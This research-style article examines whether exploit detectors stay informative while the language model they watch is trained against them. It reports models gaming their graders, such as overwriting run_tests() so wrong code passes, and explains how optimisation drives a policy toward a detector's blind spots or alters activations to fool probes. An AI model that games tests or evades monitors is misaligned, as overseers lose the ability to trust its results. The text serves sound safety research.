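# Whether an exploit detector keeps working as the model it watches adapts

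## What an exploit detector measures and how it is used in training

An exploit detector is a classifier that scores how likely it is that a language model earned its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. AI developers run such detectors on the responses a model produces during training, sometimes only to monitor it and sometimes to change what it learns. They build the detector from the exploits they know about at the time, and researchers disagree about how long its scores stay informative as the model keeps changing.

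### Reward, proxy and exploit

In reinforcement learning, a model responds to a prompt, a grader gives the response a number (the reward), and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response. Many experiments on language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy answers the same prompt several times and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. An exploit can therefore become more common without earning a perfect score, as long as it scores above its group's average.

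The reward is usually a proxy, i.e. a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the example of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write: passing them stands in for working code. When the proxy is a learned model of human preferences, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, write the standard training objective as the average over prompts x and responses y of

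R(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where R is the proxy reward, the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The true preference R* appears nowhere in the expression. Reward hacking, in their definition, is what happens when training raises R while lowering R*.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment with an exploitable flaw for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems, with 3 points for passing all the unit tests and half a point for code that compiles. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but a response could define its own run_tests(), which then replaced the grader's. A wrong solution with an empty test function earned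 the full 3.5 points. Nobody had prompted or fine-tuned the model to cheat, but all ten training runs without a countermeasure ended in reward hacking. The exploits varied. Some test functions returned immediately, some contained wrong tests that matched the wrong solution, and some printed the test values without checking anything.

### Text classifiers, LLM judges and probes

A text classifier learns from labelled examples which features of the written response are associated with exploits. The simplest kind, TF-IDF with logistic regression, uses weighted word counts. CodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on program code, uses more of the context. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both and found that TF-IDF took under a millisecond per response, while CodeBERT took about 11 milliseconds.

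An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate another model's output. Wong and colleagues gave a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, a general account of reward hacking and a description of the coding environment that left out the loophole, then asked it for a score from 0 to 10. Such a judge needs no training examples, so it is attractive as a first detector that is easy to set up. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing language models as judges. Some labelled examples may still be needed to decide which score should count as an alarm, since Wong and colleagues found their judges hard to calibrate without them.

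A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers that a model computes while it generates text. The main probe in *HACKTRACE* scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the eight highest scores. Probes are fast because the policy has already computed the activations. But training changes the policy, so the activations can change even where the text stays the same, which researchers call representation drift. This drift does not affect text classifiers, LLM judges, or the detector that Beigi and colleagues built, which reads the activations of a fixed reward model.

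### Recall, false alarms, precision and AUC

Each of these detectors scores responses and flags those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Recall is the share of exploits that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, sometimes by more than the developer intended. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of deception unrelated to programming and chose three thresholds, meant to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On real coding responses, the 1% threshold gave 13% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.8%, the 5% threshold gave 51% recall with 9.6%, and the 10% threshold gave 88% recall with almost 40%.

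AUC measures how well a detector separates exploits from honest responses, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Each pair of one exploit and one honest response counts as 1 if the exploit has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise, and AUC is the average over all pairs. A perfect detector gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5 on average, while a value below 0.5 means that exploits tend to score lower than honest responses. The probe just described has an AUC of 0.84.

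Jiang and colleagues computed AUC separately within each programming problem and then averaged over 239 problems, so that a detector could not score well just by recognising problems where cheating is likely. Word counts scored 0.953, CodeBERT 0.969 and their main probe 0.987. An LLM judge (Qwen3-8B, the same model that wrote the code) scored only 0.785 overall, with 0.995 where the test file was read-only and 0.672 where the model could edit it. These static tests used exploits made without regard to the detector, so they don't show how well it works when something optimises against it.

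The figures also depend on what counts as an exploit. Wong and colleagues count a response only if it passes its own tests and fails the real ones. Jiang and colleagues also count attempts, such as when a model tampers with one test and then fails another. In their setting with editable tests, probes trained only on successful exploits had an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65 on attempts, while probes whose training labels included attempts had an AUC of at least 0.96. The gap was much smaller with read-only tests. Because definitions differ, two studies that both report "AUC on reward hacks" may be measuring different things.

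Precision is the share of alarms that are real exploits, and it depends on how common exploits are. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for medical tests, where the problem is the same. With π for the share of responses that are exploits,

precision = recall · π / (recall · π + false-positive rate · (1 − π)).

Exploits can be very rare. An audit in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open 35-billion-parameter model, found four confirmed exploits in 4,352 agent runs. On a similar set of runs, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 221 alarms, of which fewer than four would be real.

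### Watching, screening, penalty and gating

Detecting an exploit is separate from deciding what to do about it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes training software in which one component checks the output for various kinds of fault, and a separate setting determines whether a flagged output is only recorded, left out of the update, or penalized.

Developers can use a detector only to watch a model, recording its scores without using them in the reward. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), an LLM judge based on GPT-4o watched a model in training this way, reading its reasoning and actions. Two exploits spread to nearly all the training environments before staff noticed and patched the bugs. OpenAI also watches its internal agent deployments this way.

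Screening drops flagged responses from the training data. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes screening that excludes confirmed exploits and can set suspicious cases aside for review.

Jiang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, giving R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight. At λ = 0.5, an exploit that passes the tests and has a detector score of 1 still receives 0.5, more than the 0 for an honest failure with a detector score of 0. At λ = 10, the same exploit receives −9. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports a related finding from experiments with a stronger checker. A small budget of checks suppressed reward hacking when caught exploits received a lower reward than honest failures, but not when they received the same reward.

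Gating multiplies the reward by the detector's confidence that the response is genuine. Beigi and colleagues use R · A^γ, where R is the reward, A is that confidence and γ sets how sharply low confidence reduces the reward. With A = 0.1, a reward of 10 shrinks to 1 at γ = 1 and to 0.1 at γ = 2. They freeze the detector's parameters while the policy trains.

Penalty and gating make the detector's output part of the reward that the policy is trained to maximise. The policy can then gain by giving up exploits or by producing exploits that the detector scores as honest, and the reward does not distinguish the two. Screening also exerts pressure, though less obviously, because the policy learns nothing from a dropped exploit, while an exploit that the detector misses keeps its full reward and becomes more probable. Watching is the only use that gives the policy no incentive to produce responses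 the detector scores as honest, and this holds only as long as nobody uses the alarms to decide which responses or versions of the model to keep.

### Two ways for the signal to fail

A detector can lose accuracy because exploits change for reasons unrelated to it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an example. Coding agents could find a bug's official fix in leaked project history, and later in training many new exploits emerged, including reconnecting the local copy of a project to its online source. A classifier that had learned only the earlier exploit would have encountered unfamiliar behavior, even with no detector score in the reward.

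Training may instead favour exploits that the detector misses. Jiang and colleagues saw this when they used the word-count classifier as a penalty. By step 240, its AUC on the policy's own passing responses had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, meaning that it usually scored exploits as more honest than honest solutions. A probe that was not used in that training run still flagged 96% of the exploits, so they remained detectable, though not by the classifier that the policy was trained against.

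Fresh examples may repair a detector that has merely gone out of date, but if training pushes the model to evade the detector, it will push the model to evade the repaired version too. A drop in recall does not show which problem a detector has. In another of Wong and colleagues' environments, the model wrote short biographies and learned to pad them with invented facts. Their probe caught 68% of exploits in labelled examples from the task, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The probe was also part of the training signal, so it may have been out of date, the model may have learned to evade it, or both.

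### Why alarm counts mislead

During training, developers often have only a count of alarms and no recall figure. Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks 10,000 responses, of which 500 are exploits. After further training, the policy produces 2,000 exploits in 10,000 responses, and the detector's recall has dropped to 40% with its false-positive rate unchanged.

| | Before | After further training |
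|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 500 | 2,000 |
| Exploits caught | 450 | 800 |
| False alarms | 475 | 400 |
| Total alarms | 925 | 1,200 |
| Precision | 49% | 67% |
| Exploits missed | 50 | 1,200 |

The number of missed exploits has risen 24-fold, even though everything visible from the alarms has improved. There are more alarms, and someone who checked each one by hand would find that a larger share is real.

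The alarm rate is a single number with three unknowns behind it: recall, the false-positive rate and the share of exploits. The same 1,200 alarms could come from 500 exploits at the old recall if the false-positive rate had crept up to about 8%. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect tests with a formula that *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives from this relation:

share of exploits = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

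Knowing the detector's recall and false-positive rate makes it possible to estimate the true exploit rate from the flag rate. With the old recall of 0.90 and the old false-positive rate of 0.05, a flag rate of 0.12 gives an estimate of (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. That is 824 exploits out of 10,000, when there are really 2,000.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled old data and unlabelled new data do not determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data without sufficient assumptions about how the data changed. One common assumption is that exploits look the same as before and only their share differs. Another is that the mix of responses changes within the range already seen, but each response is as likely to be an exploit as before. A method that is correct under one assumption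 gives wrong answers under the other, and a policy that invents a new kind of exploit can violate both.

Alarm counts therefore cannot show whether a detector still works. Checking this requires fresh labelled exploits from the current policy, and the sample must include unflagged responses, since those contain the exploits the detector missed. In the example, 200 random unflagged responses would contain about one exploit before the change and about 27 after it. Wong and colleagues could label every response by running the real tests, and Jiang and colleagues combined hidden tests with an LLM judge and a human audit of 305 cases. Labels are harder to get outside such experiments. Garg and colleagues call collecting them prohibitively expensive, especially when the data keeps shifting, as it does while the policy trains.

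## Why a fixed detector loses information under optimisation

A frozen detector can lose almost all its recall even if the policy never discovers a new kind of exploit. Training only has to make the exploits the detector misses more common and the ones it catches rarer. Jiang and colleagues call this a feedback loop, because optimisation changes the behaviour the detector must recognise. A standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL term shows how large the effect can be.

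### The penalised objective and its optimum

Suppose training uses the detector as a penalty and maximises, for each prompt x,

E[R(x, y) − λD(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is a response, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. E is the average over responses drawn from π. R is the proxy reward. D is the detector's score, which for simplicity is 1 for a flagged response and 0 otherwise, and λ is the number of reward points subtracted for a flag. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. As before, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

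To find the best policy, write r for R − λD and define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π* / π₀) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r makes the π₀ terms cancel, and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

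Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) derives the formula this way, and *EXACT* (2026) uses Lagrange multipliers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which π₀ is the prior and exp(r / β) acts as the evidence.

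Z cancels when we compare two responses, so the ratio of their probabilities under the optimum is their ratio under the starting policy multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂) / β). When β is large, this factor is close to 1 and the policy stays near its start. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the starting policy can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. If two exploits have the same proxy reward but the detector flags only the first, the factor is exp(−λ / β). The odds that the detector catches a random exploit are therefore multiplied by this factor, regardless of the honest responses.

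### A worked example

Suppose 99% of the starting policy's responses are honest and earn a proxy reward of 0.5 on average. Another 0.9% are exploits that the detector flags, and 0.1% are exploits that it misses. Both kinds of exploit earn a proxy reward of 1. The detector has 90% recall and no false positives, and λ is 1.

After the penalty, honest responses get a reward of 0.5, detected exploits 0 and undetected exploits 1. Giving every honest response the same reward is a simplification. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies their starting shares by e⁵ ≈ 148, e⁰ = 1 and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, which gives 146.9, 0.009 and 22.0. Dividing each of these by their total, about 169, gives the new shares. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

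| | Honest | Detected exploits | Undetected exploits | Recall on exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| β = 1 | 99.3% | 0.55% | 0.17% | 77% |
| β = 0.2 | 98.7% | 0.07% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 87% | 0.005% | 13% | 0.04% |
| β = 0.05 | 4.3% | about 0 | 96% | about 0 |

The detector's verdict on every individual response is the same in all five rows. Only the mix of responses has changed.

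At β = 1 the penalty works as intended, reducing the total share of exploits from 1% to about 0.7%. At β = 0.1 the detector still helps, since exploits make up 13% of responses instead of the 60% they would reach without a penalty. But it is nearly useless for measuring them, because flagged exploits have fallen from 0.9% of responses to 0.005% while the true share has risen from 1% to 13%.

A heavier penalty does not reduce undetected exploits, because it applies only to detected ones. Raising λ from 1 to 10 leaves their share at 13%. Better recall lowers the value of β below which undetected exploits outnumber honest responses. In this example, that threshold is about 0.072 with a starting recall of 90%, 0.054 with 99%, and 0.043 with 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the detector's misses lowers the threshold by less than the one before, because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of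 the starting share of undetected exploits.

### Patterned and random errors

Now suppose the detector still catches 90% of exploits, but its misses are random. Every exploit has an independent 10% chance of being missed each time the detector scores it, so each has an average reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the exploits' starting share of 1% has a weight of 0.01 · e¹ ≈ 0.027, against 146.9 for honest responses. Exploits therefore fall to about 0.02% of the output, and recall on those that remain is still 90%.

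The two detectors are equally accurate on the starting policy's responses, so a static test would not distinguish them. But at β = 0.1, the detector with patterned errors leaves about 700 times as many exploits as the one with random errors. This happens because the policy is trained on average reward, so only a response's average detector score affects the optimum. Random errors give every exploit the same average score, whereas patterned errors give some exploits a low score every time, and training can make those exploits more common. Wong and colleagues found a similar contrast in their training runs, where simulated detectors with random errors often did better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

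The error has to be random on each draw. If a developer chose the 0.1% of undetected exploits by lottery before training, they would still be a fixed blind spot for the policy to find. Sampling an LLM judge's answers at random does not solve the problem either if the judge gives some exploits lower scores on average. The noise averages out over many responses, and the policy moves towards the exploits with the lowest average scores.

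Random errors are also harmless only while the average penalty is large enough. In the example, an exploit's average value is 1 − 0.9λ, which falls below honest work's 0.5 only when λ is above about 0.56. With a smaller penalty, exploits would have a higher average value than honest work despite the detector, and they would spread. The detector would still catch 90% of them, so it would remain informative.

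### The policy needs only the detector's scores

The policy does not need access to the detector's parameters to evade it. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ along the gradient, i.e. the direction in which a small change raises average reward fastest. With f(y) for the reward minus the penalty, the average is the sum of π(y) · f(y) over all responses. When f does not depend on θ, differentiating changes only the probabilities, and since ∇π = π · ∇log π,

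∇E[f(y)] = E[f(y) · ∇log π(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy produces. Each response contributes the direction that would make it more probable, multiplied by its score. The detector enters only as a number within f. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, point out that f can be a black box with only its output observed. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the method also works for discrete outputs such as text, though its estimates can be very noisy. This kind of training therefore works with a judge behind an API that returns only a score.

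A single GRPO update illustrates this. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains 15 honest ones with a reward of 0.5 each and one undetected exploit with a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.53, so the exploit is 0.47 above it and each honest response is 0.03 below. The update makes the exploit more probable. If the detector had flagged the exploit, its reward would be 0 and the average would be 0.47, so the update would make it less probable. Over thousands of groups, these updates push the policy towards the detector's blind spots without any estimate of where they are.

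Representation drift complicates the calculation for a probe, because D then depends on θ. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) covers the general case, in which the parameters affect both the distribution of outputs and the function that scores them. The gradient then has a second term, here −λ · E[∇D(y)]. Following this term changes the activations so that the probe's score falls while the text stays the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the term out. Direct backpropagation through the detector computes it, which gives the policy detailed information about how to lower the score of every response, including those it would have written anyway.

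In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried both approaches with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their coding environment had three known exploits, and the prompt described them and told the model not to use them. They built their main detector, RET, from the original model's activations on synthetic text and froze it. In one set of runs, the detector affected only the reward. Flagged tokens received −4, and a response with at least 20 high-scoring tokens lost its four-point bonus for passing the tests. In another set, they left the reward unchanged and added a penalty to the training loss, with gradients passing through the frozen detector into the model.

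Each version had three training runs of 720 steps. When RET affected only the reward, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and a simple linear probe did equally well. Backpropagating through RET kept hacking low for roughly 300 steps, but then failed in all three runs. A variant of RET with a different output layer failed in only one of three runs.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed the trained models 553 labelled responses from an earlier experiment. After reward-only training, RET and the linear probe still flagged nearly all of the exploits. After direct backpropagation, none of the four detectors they tested flagged any response. The text was identical, so the change must have come from the activations. RET's scores had fallen below the old threshold, but they still separated exploit tokens from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.99. A new threshold might have made the alarms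 work again, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of gradients. In the direct-backpropagation runs, the policy had detailed information about how to lower the detector's score, but it also had a strong incentive to keep using exploits because they still earned full reward for passing the tests. Withholding gradients also does not guarantee that a probe will keep working. Wong and colleagues observed representation drift in runs where their probe affected the policy only through the reward. This may happen because an update that favours a low-scoring response also strengthens the activations that came with it.

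### Covariate shift

*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the conditional distribution of outputs, P(y | x), stays the same. For a text-based exploit detector, the input is the prompt and response, and the output is the label "exploit" or "honest". Training the watched model causes covariate shift because it changes how often each response appears but not whether a given response is an exploit.

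With enough data, a model that can represent the true relationship learns the right answer for every input, so covariate shift (a change in which inputs are common) does it no lasting harm. Covariate shift can do harm when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right answer for every input. The best setting then depends on which inputs are common.

In the worked example, suppose the detector's features cannot distinguish undetected exploits from honest responses, so it has to flag both or neither. Under the starting policy, flagging neither is wrong on 0.1% of responses, while flagging both is wrong on 99%. Any sensible training procedure would choose to flag neither, and a million more examples from the same policy would not change that choice. At β = 0.05, flagging neither is wrong on 96% of responses and flagging both is wrong on 4%, so flagging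 both is now the better choice, but the frozen detector still flags neither.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same argument about reward models. Developers fit a reward model to responses from the starting policy. Once the policy has changed, the parameters that were best for the old responses are generally no longer best for the new ones, even with unlimited original data. The reward model's errors then feed into the policy gradient, so training may fail to reach the best policy however long it runs.

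In principle, old examples can substitute for new ones if each is weighted by how much more common it has become. The asymptotically optimal weight is the ratio of the example's new probability to its old one, according to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. At β = 0.1, an undetected exploit in the worked example would get a weight of about 130, and a detected exploit about 0.006. A sample of 10,000 old responses would contain only about ten undetected exploits, so the correction would depend almost entirely on those ten. This is why Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Reweighting also could not fix the detector that has to flag both undetected exploits and honest responses or neither. It would make that detector flag everything it used to pass, including the honest responses.

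When the detector's score is part of the reward, training shifts the model towards responses with high proxy reward and low detector scores, which include the exploits the detector misses. An ordinary covariate shift has no particular direction, so a spam filter might meet new vocabulary that happens to be easy to classify.

### How true reward changes with distance

Researchers measured this kind of failure in reward models before they studied it in exploit detectors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a known "true" reward, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning,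 they found that the true score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. (They write β for b, which is not the KL price in the objective above.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The true score returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as far out in d and 7.4 times as far in KL.

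Random error alone would not produce this curve. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with a higher proxy score still raises the true reward on average, but by less than the proxy score rises. With equal variances for reward and noise, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their true reward declined more slowly.

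*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting policy adds no true reward and may reduce it.

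They tested the dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and √log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. In some settings log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. √log M rises by only 40% across that 500-fold range, much as each tenfold cut in the detector's misses brought only modest protection in the worked example.

These constants do not carry over to exploit detectors. Gao and colleagues found that even in their own experiments, KL was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than picking the best of n responses. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and warned that the formula might not hold for stronger ones. A limit on KL that protects average reward may also fail to protect recall. In the worked example at β = 0.2, recall falls from 90% to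 5.7%, but the KL divergence is only 0.026. By Gao and colleagues' formula, picking the better of two responses gives a KL of 0.19. Exploits were rare to begin with, so even a drastic change in which ones appear barely affects the total KL.

### When the argument fails

The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. An undetected exploit has to appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models give every response some positive probability, but for a long response it can be extremely small. Wong and colleagues' coding runs drew 256 responses per step for 400 steps, a total of 102,400. An exploit that appears once in a million responses would have about a 10% chance of appearing in such a run, if its probability stayed constant. If the 0.1% in the worked example were one in a million instead, undetected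 exploits would still make up about 95% of the output under the formula at β = 0.03, but in practice the policy would probably never produce one during training.

Hacking may have stayed near zero in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward-only runs because the detector had no blind spot the policy could reach, which left no undetected exploits to reinforce. The detector had flagged every exploit in the 553 responses from a version of the model that had learned to hack. But their rules for labelling exploits looked for known patterns, so they might have missed a new kind of exploit. When they used the detector to steer responses instead of to train the model, the known exploits disappeared, but a separate check then found answers that returned memorised test outputs.

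Evasion may also be harder than honest work, because disguising an exploit takes effort and can make it less likely to pass the tests. If undetected exploits earned only 0.4 in the worked example, against 0.5 for honest responses, they would fall from 0.1% of the output to 0.04% at β = 0.1 and to 0.01% at β = 0.05. Stronger optimisation would then make undetected exploits rarer.

Wong and colleagues calculated this balance for a simulated detector with 90% accuracy and random errors. A hack earns 3.5 points and a flag subtracts 3, so a hack's expected value is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. At a solve rate of 35% and a false-positive rate of 10%, an honest attempt that compiles has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. By this calculation, honest work has a higher expected value than hacking whenever the policy solves more than 20% of the problems. But an exploit that the detector always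 misses earns the full 3.5 points, which honest attempts can match on average only by solving every problem without a false alarm.

Easier problems should therefore make exploits less attractive, and Wong and colleagues found that they do. With no detector, 60% of runs on an easier set of problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 100% on the harder set. When hacking did emerge on the easier set, it started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems were not merely delaying the hacking.

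Finally, optimisation may stop early. A high β limits how far the policy moves, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score as ending training sooner. The protection this gives depends on the errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when extreme errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty can bring arbitrarily large true gains. When extreme errors are more common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The worked example has no extreme errors, since rewards never exceed 1, but honest work earns at most 0.5. Loosening the penalty therefore leads to undetected exploits, which earn more.

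Stopping training early can also make a detector look more robust than it is. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, backpropagating through RET and using it only in the reward both kept hacking low for the first 300 steps. Only further training showed that one held up better than the other.

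## Theory of detectors that respond to the policy

Developers can predict how the policy will learn to evade a detector and design the detector with that in mind, or they can retrain it on new exploits as they appear. Most of the theory for both approaches comes from work on spam filters, loan decisions and image generators.

### Anticipating the opponent

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game. A spammer can change spam but not legitimate mail, each change has a cost, and getting a message delivered is worth a fixed amount. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost changes that get the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. In the experiments, delivery was worth 20 and adding a word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

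The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, which adds up evidence word by word, so words typical of legitimate mail count in a message's favour. The adversary-aware filter works backwards from the message it receives, x′, to the messages that a spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

A message that only just looks innocent becomes suspicious, because that is where disguised spam ends up.

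Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and an adversary-aware one on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer altered them and all 481 after the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages and raised no false alarms. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. But the simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy that the adversary-aware filter was designed to counter, and each side was given the other's costs.

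### What changes when the detector commits first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier and a player called Contestant may then alter the input. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and it alters the input only if the cost of doing so is less than 2.

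In their example, a school predicts success from the number of books in a family's home. Suppose an extra book costs 0.02 and the school wants families that originally owned more than 200. Families will buy almost 100 books to get in, so a threshold of 200 would admit anyone who started with more than 100. A threshold of 300 admits exactly the right families, but those with 201 to 299 books must buy some they don't need. A stricter exploit detector could likewise force honest responses to change.

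Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind is as good as any classifier when costs are separable. Roughly, this means that each input has a difficulty score, and moving to a higher-scoring input costs the difference between the scores. The best classifier then ranks inputs only by this score. A feature that predicts quality well is useless if faking it costs nothing, as might be true of the tone of code comments for an exploit detector. For general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

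The order of moves matters because the second player can react to the first player's choice. Suppose there are two exploits, A and B, and a detector can check each response for only one of them. If it always checks for A, the policy can use B and the detector catches nothing. If it picks a check at random for each response, it catches half of the exploits whichever one the policy uses. A detector that moves first can therefore do better by choosing its checks at random, just as random errors did less damage than patterned ones.

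Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, explain when a learner can safely ignore the order of moves and play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing strategy alone. The game must have only one equilibrium, the opponent must play it too, and the opponent must know nothing about the chosen model before producing data. The last condition fails when a spammer can probe the filter, or when a policy receives the detector's scores as part of its reward.

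Their alternative is a Stackelberg game, in which the learner moves first and chooses parameters w to minimise

loss(w, data that the opponent would produce in response to w).

A frozen detector also moves first, but developers usually fit it to exploits they already have rather than to those the policy will develop in response. The Stackelberg problem is hard because each candidate set of detector parameters w requires solving the opponent's optimization problem. Brückner and Scheffer found a special case that standard software can solve, but only to a local optimum.

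One study trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of each of four email collections, then tested them on later mail. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. Compared with a Nash filter, it did better in 16 and worse in 14, so anticipating the opponent helped much more than modelling who moves first. The senders of the later mail had never encountered these filters, so the experiment measured how well the filters coped with changing spam in general, not with evasion aimed at them.

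Recorded data can also mislead about which detector would have been best. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) compares two kinds of regret, meaning how much worse a series of classifiers did than the best single one. External regret takes the inputs as they were, while Stackelberg regret accounts for how people would have responded to a different classifier. The paper proves that in the worst case, keeping one kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A detector that would have caught every exploit in last month's logs may therefore be a poor choice, because the policy would have produced different exploits against it.

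### The best detector against a known policy

If the developer knows how often the policy produces each response, the best detector has a simple formula. The formula comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced a method (GANs) for training an image generator against a classifier, called the discriminator, that tries to tell generated images from real ones.

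Let h(y) be the probability of response y among honest responses and e(y) its probability among exploits, with equal numbers of each. As in the gating formula, A(y) is the detector's confidence that y is genuine. Training with the usual logarithmic loss maximises h log A + e log(1 − A) for each response. Setting the derivative h/A − e/(1 − A) to zero gives

A*(y) = h(y) / (h(y) + e(y)).

If a share π of responses are exploits, (1 − π)h replaces h and πe replaces e.

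When h and e are equal, A* is ½ and the detector does no better than chance. Suppose its only input is whether a response is short, medium or long, and that 60% of honest responses are short, 30% medium and 10% long. The table compares two detectors, one fitted to the first row and then frozen, and the other refitted to each row.

| Exploits: short / medium / long | AUC, frozen detector | AUC, refitted detector |
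|---|---|---|
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.345 | 0.655 |

In the second row, exploits have the same lengths as honest responses, so refitting the detector doesn't help. In the third row, exploits have become shorter than honest responses. The frozen detector now ranks them as more honest than honest responses, but the refitted detector scores short responses as more suspicious.

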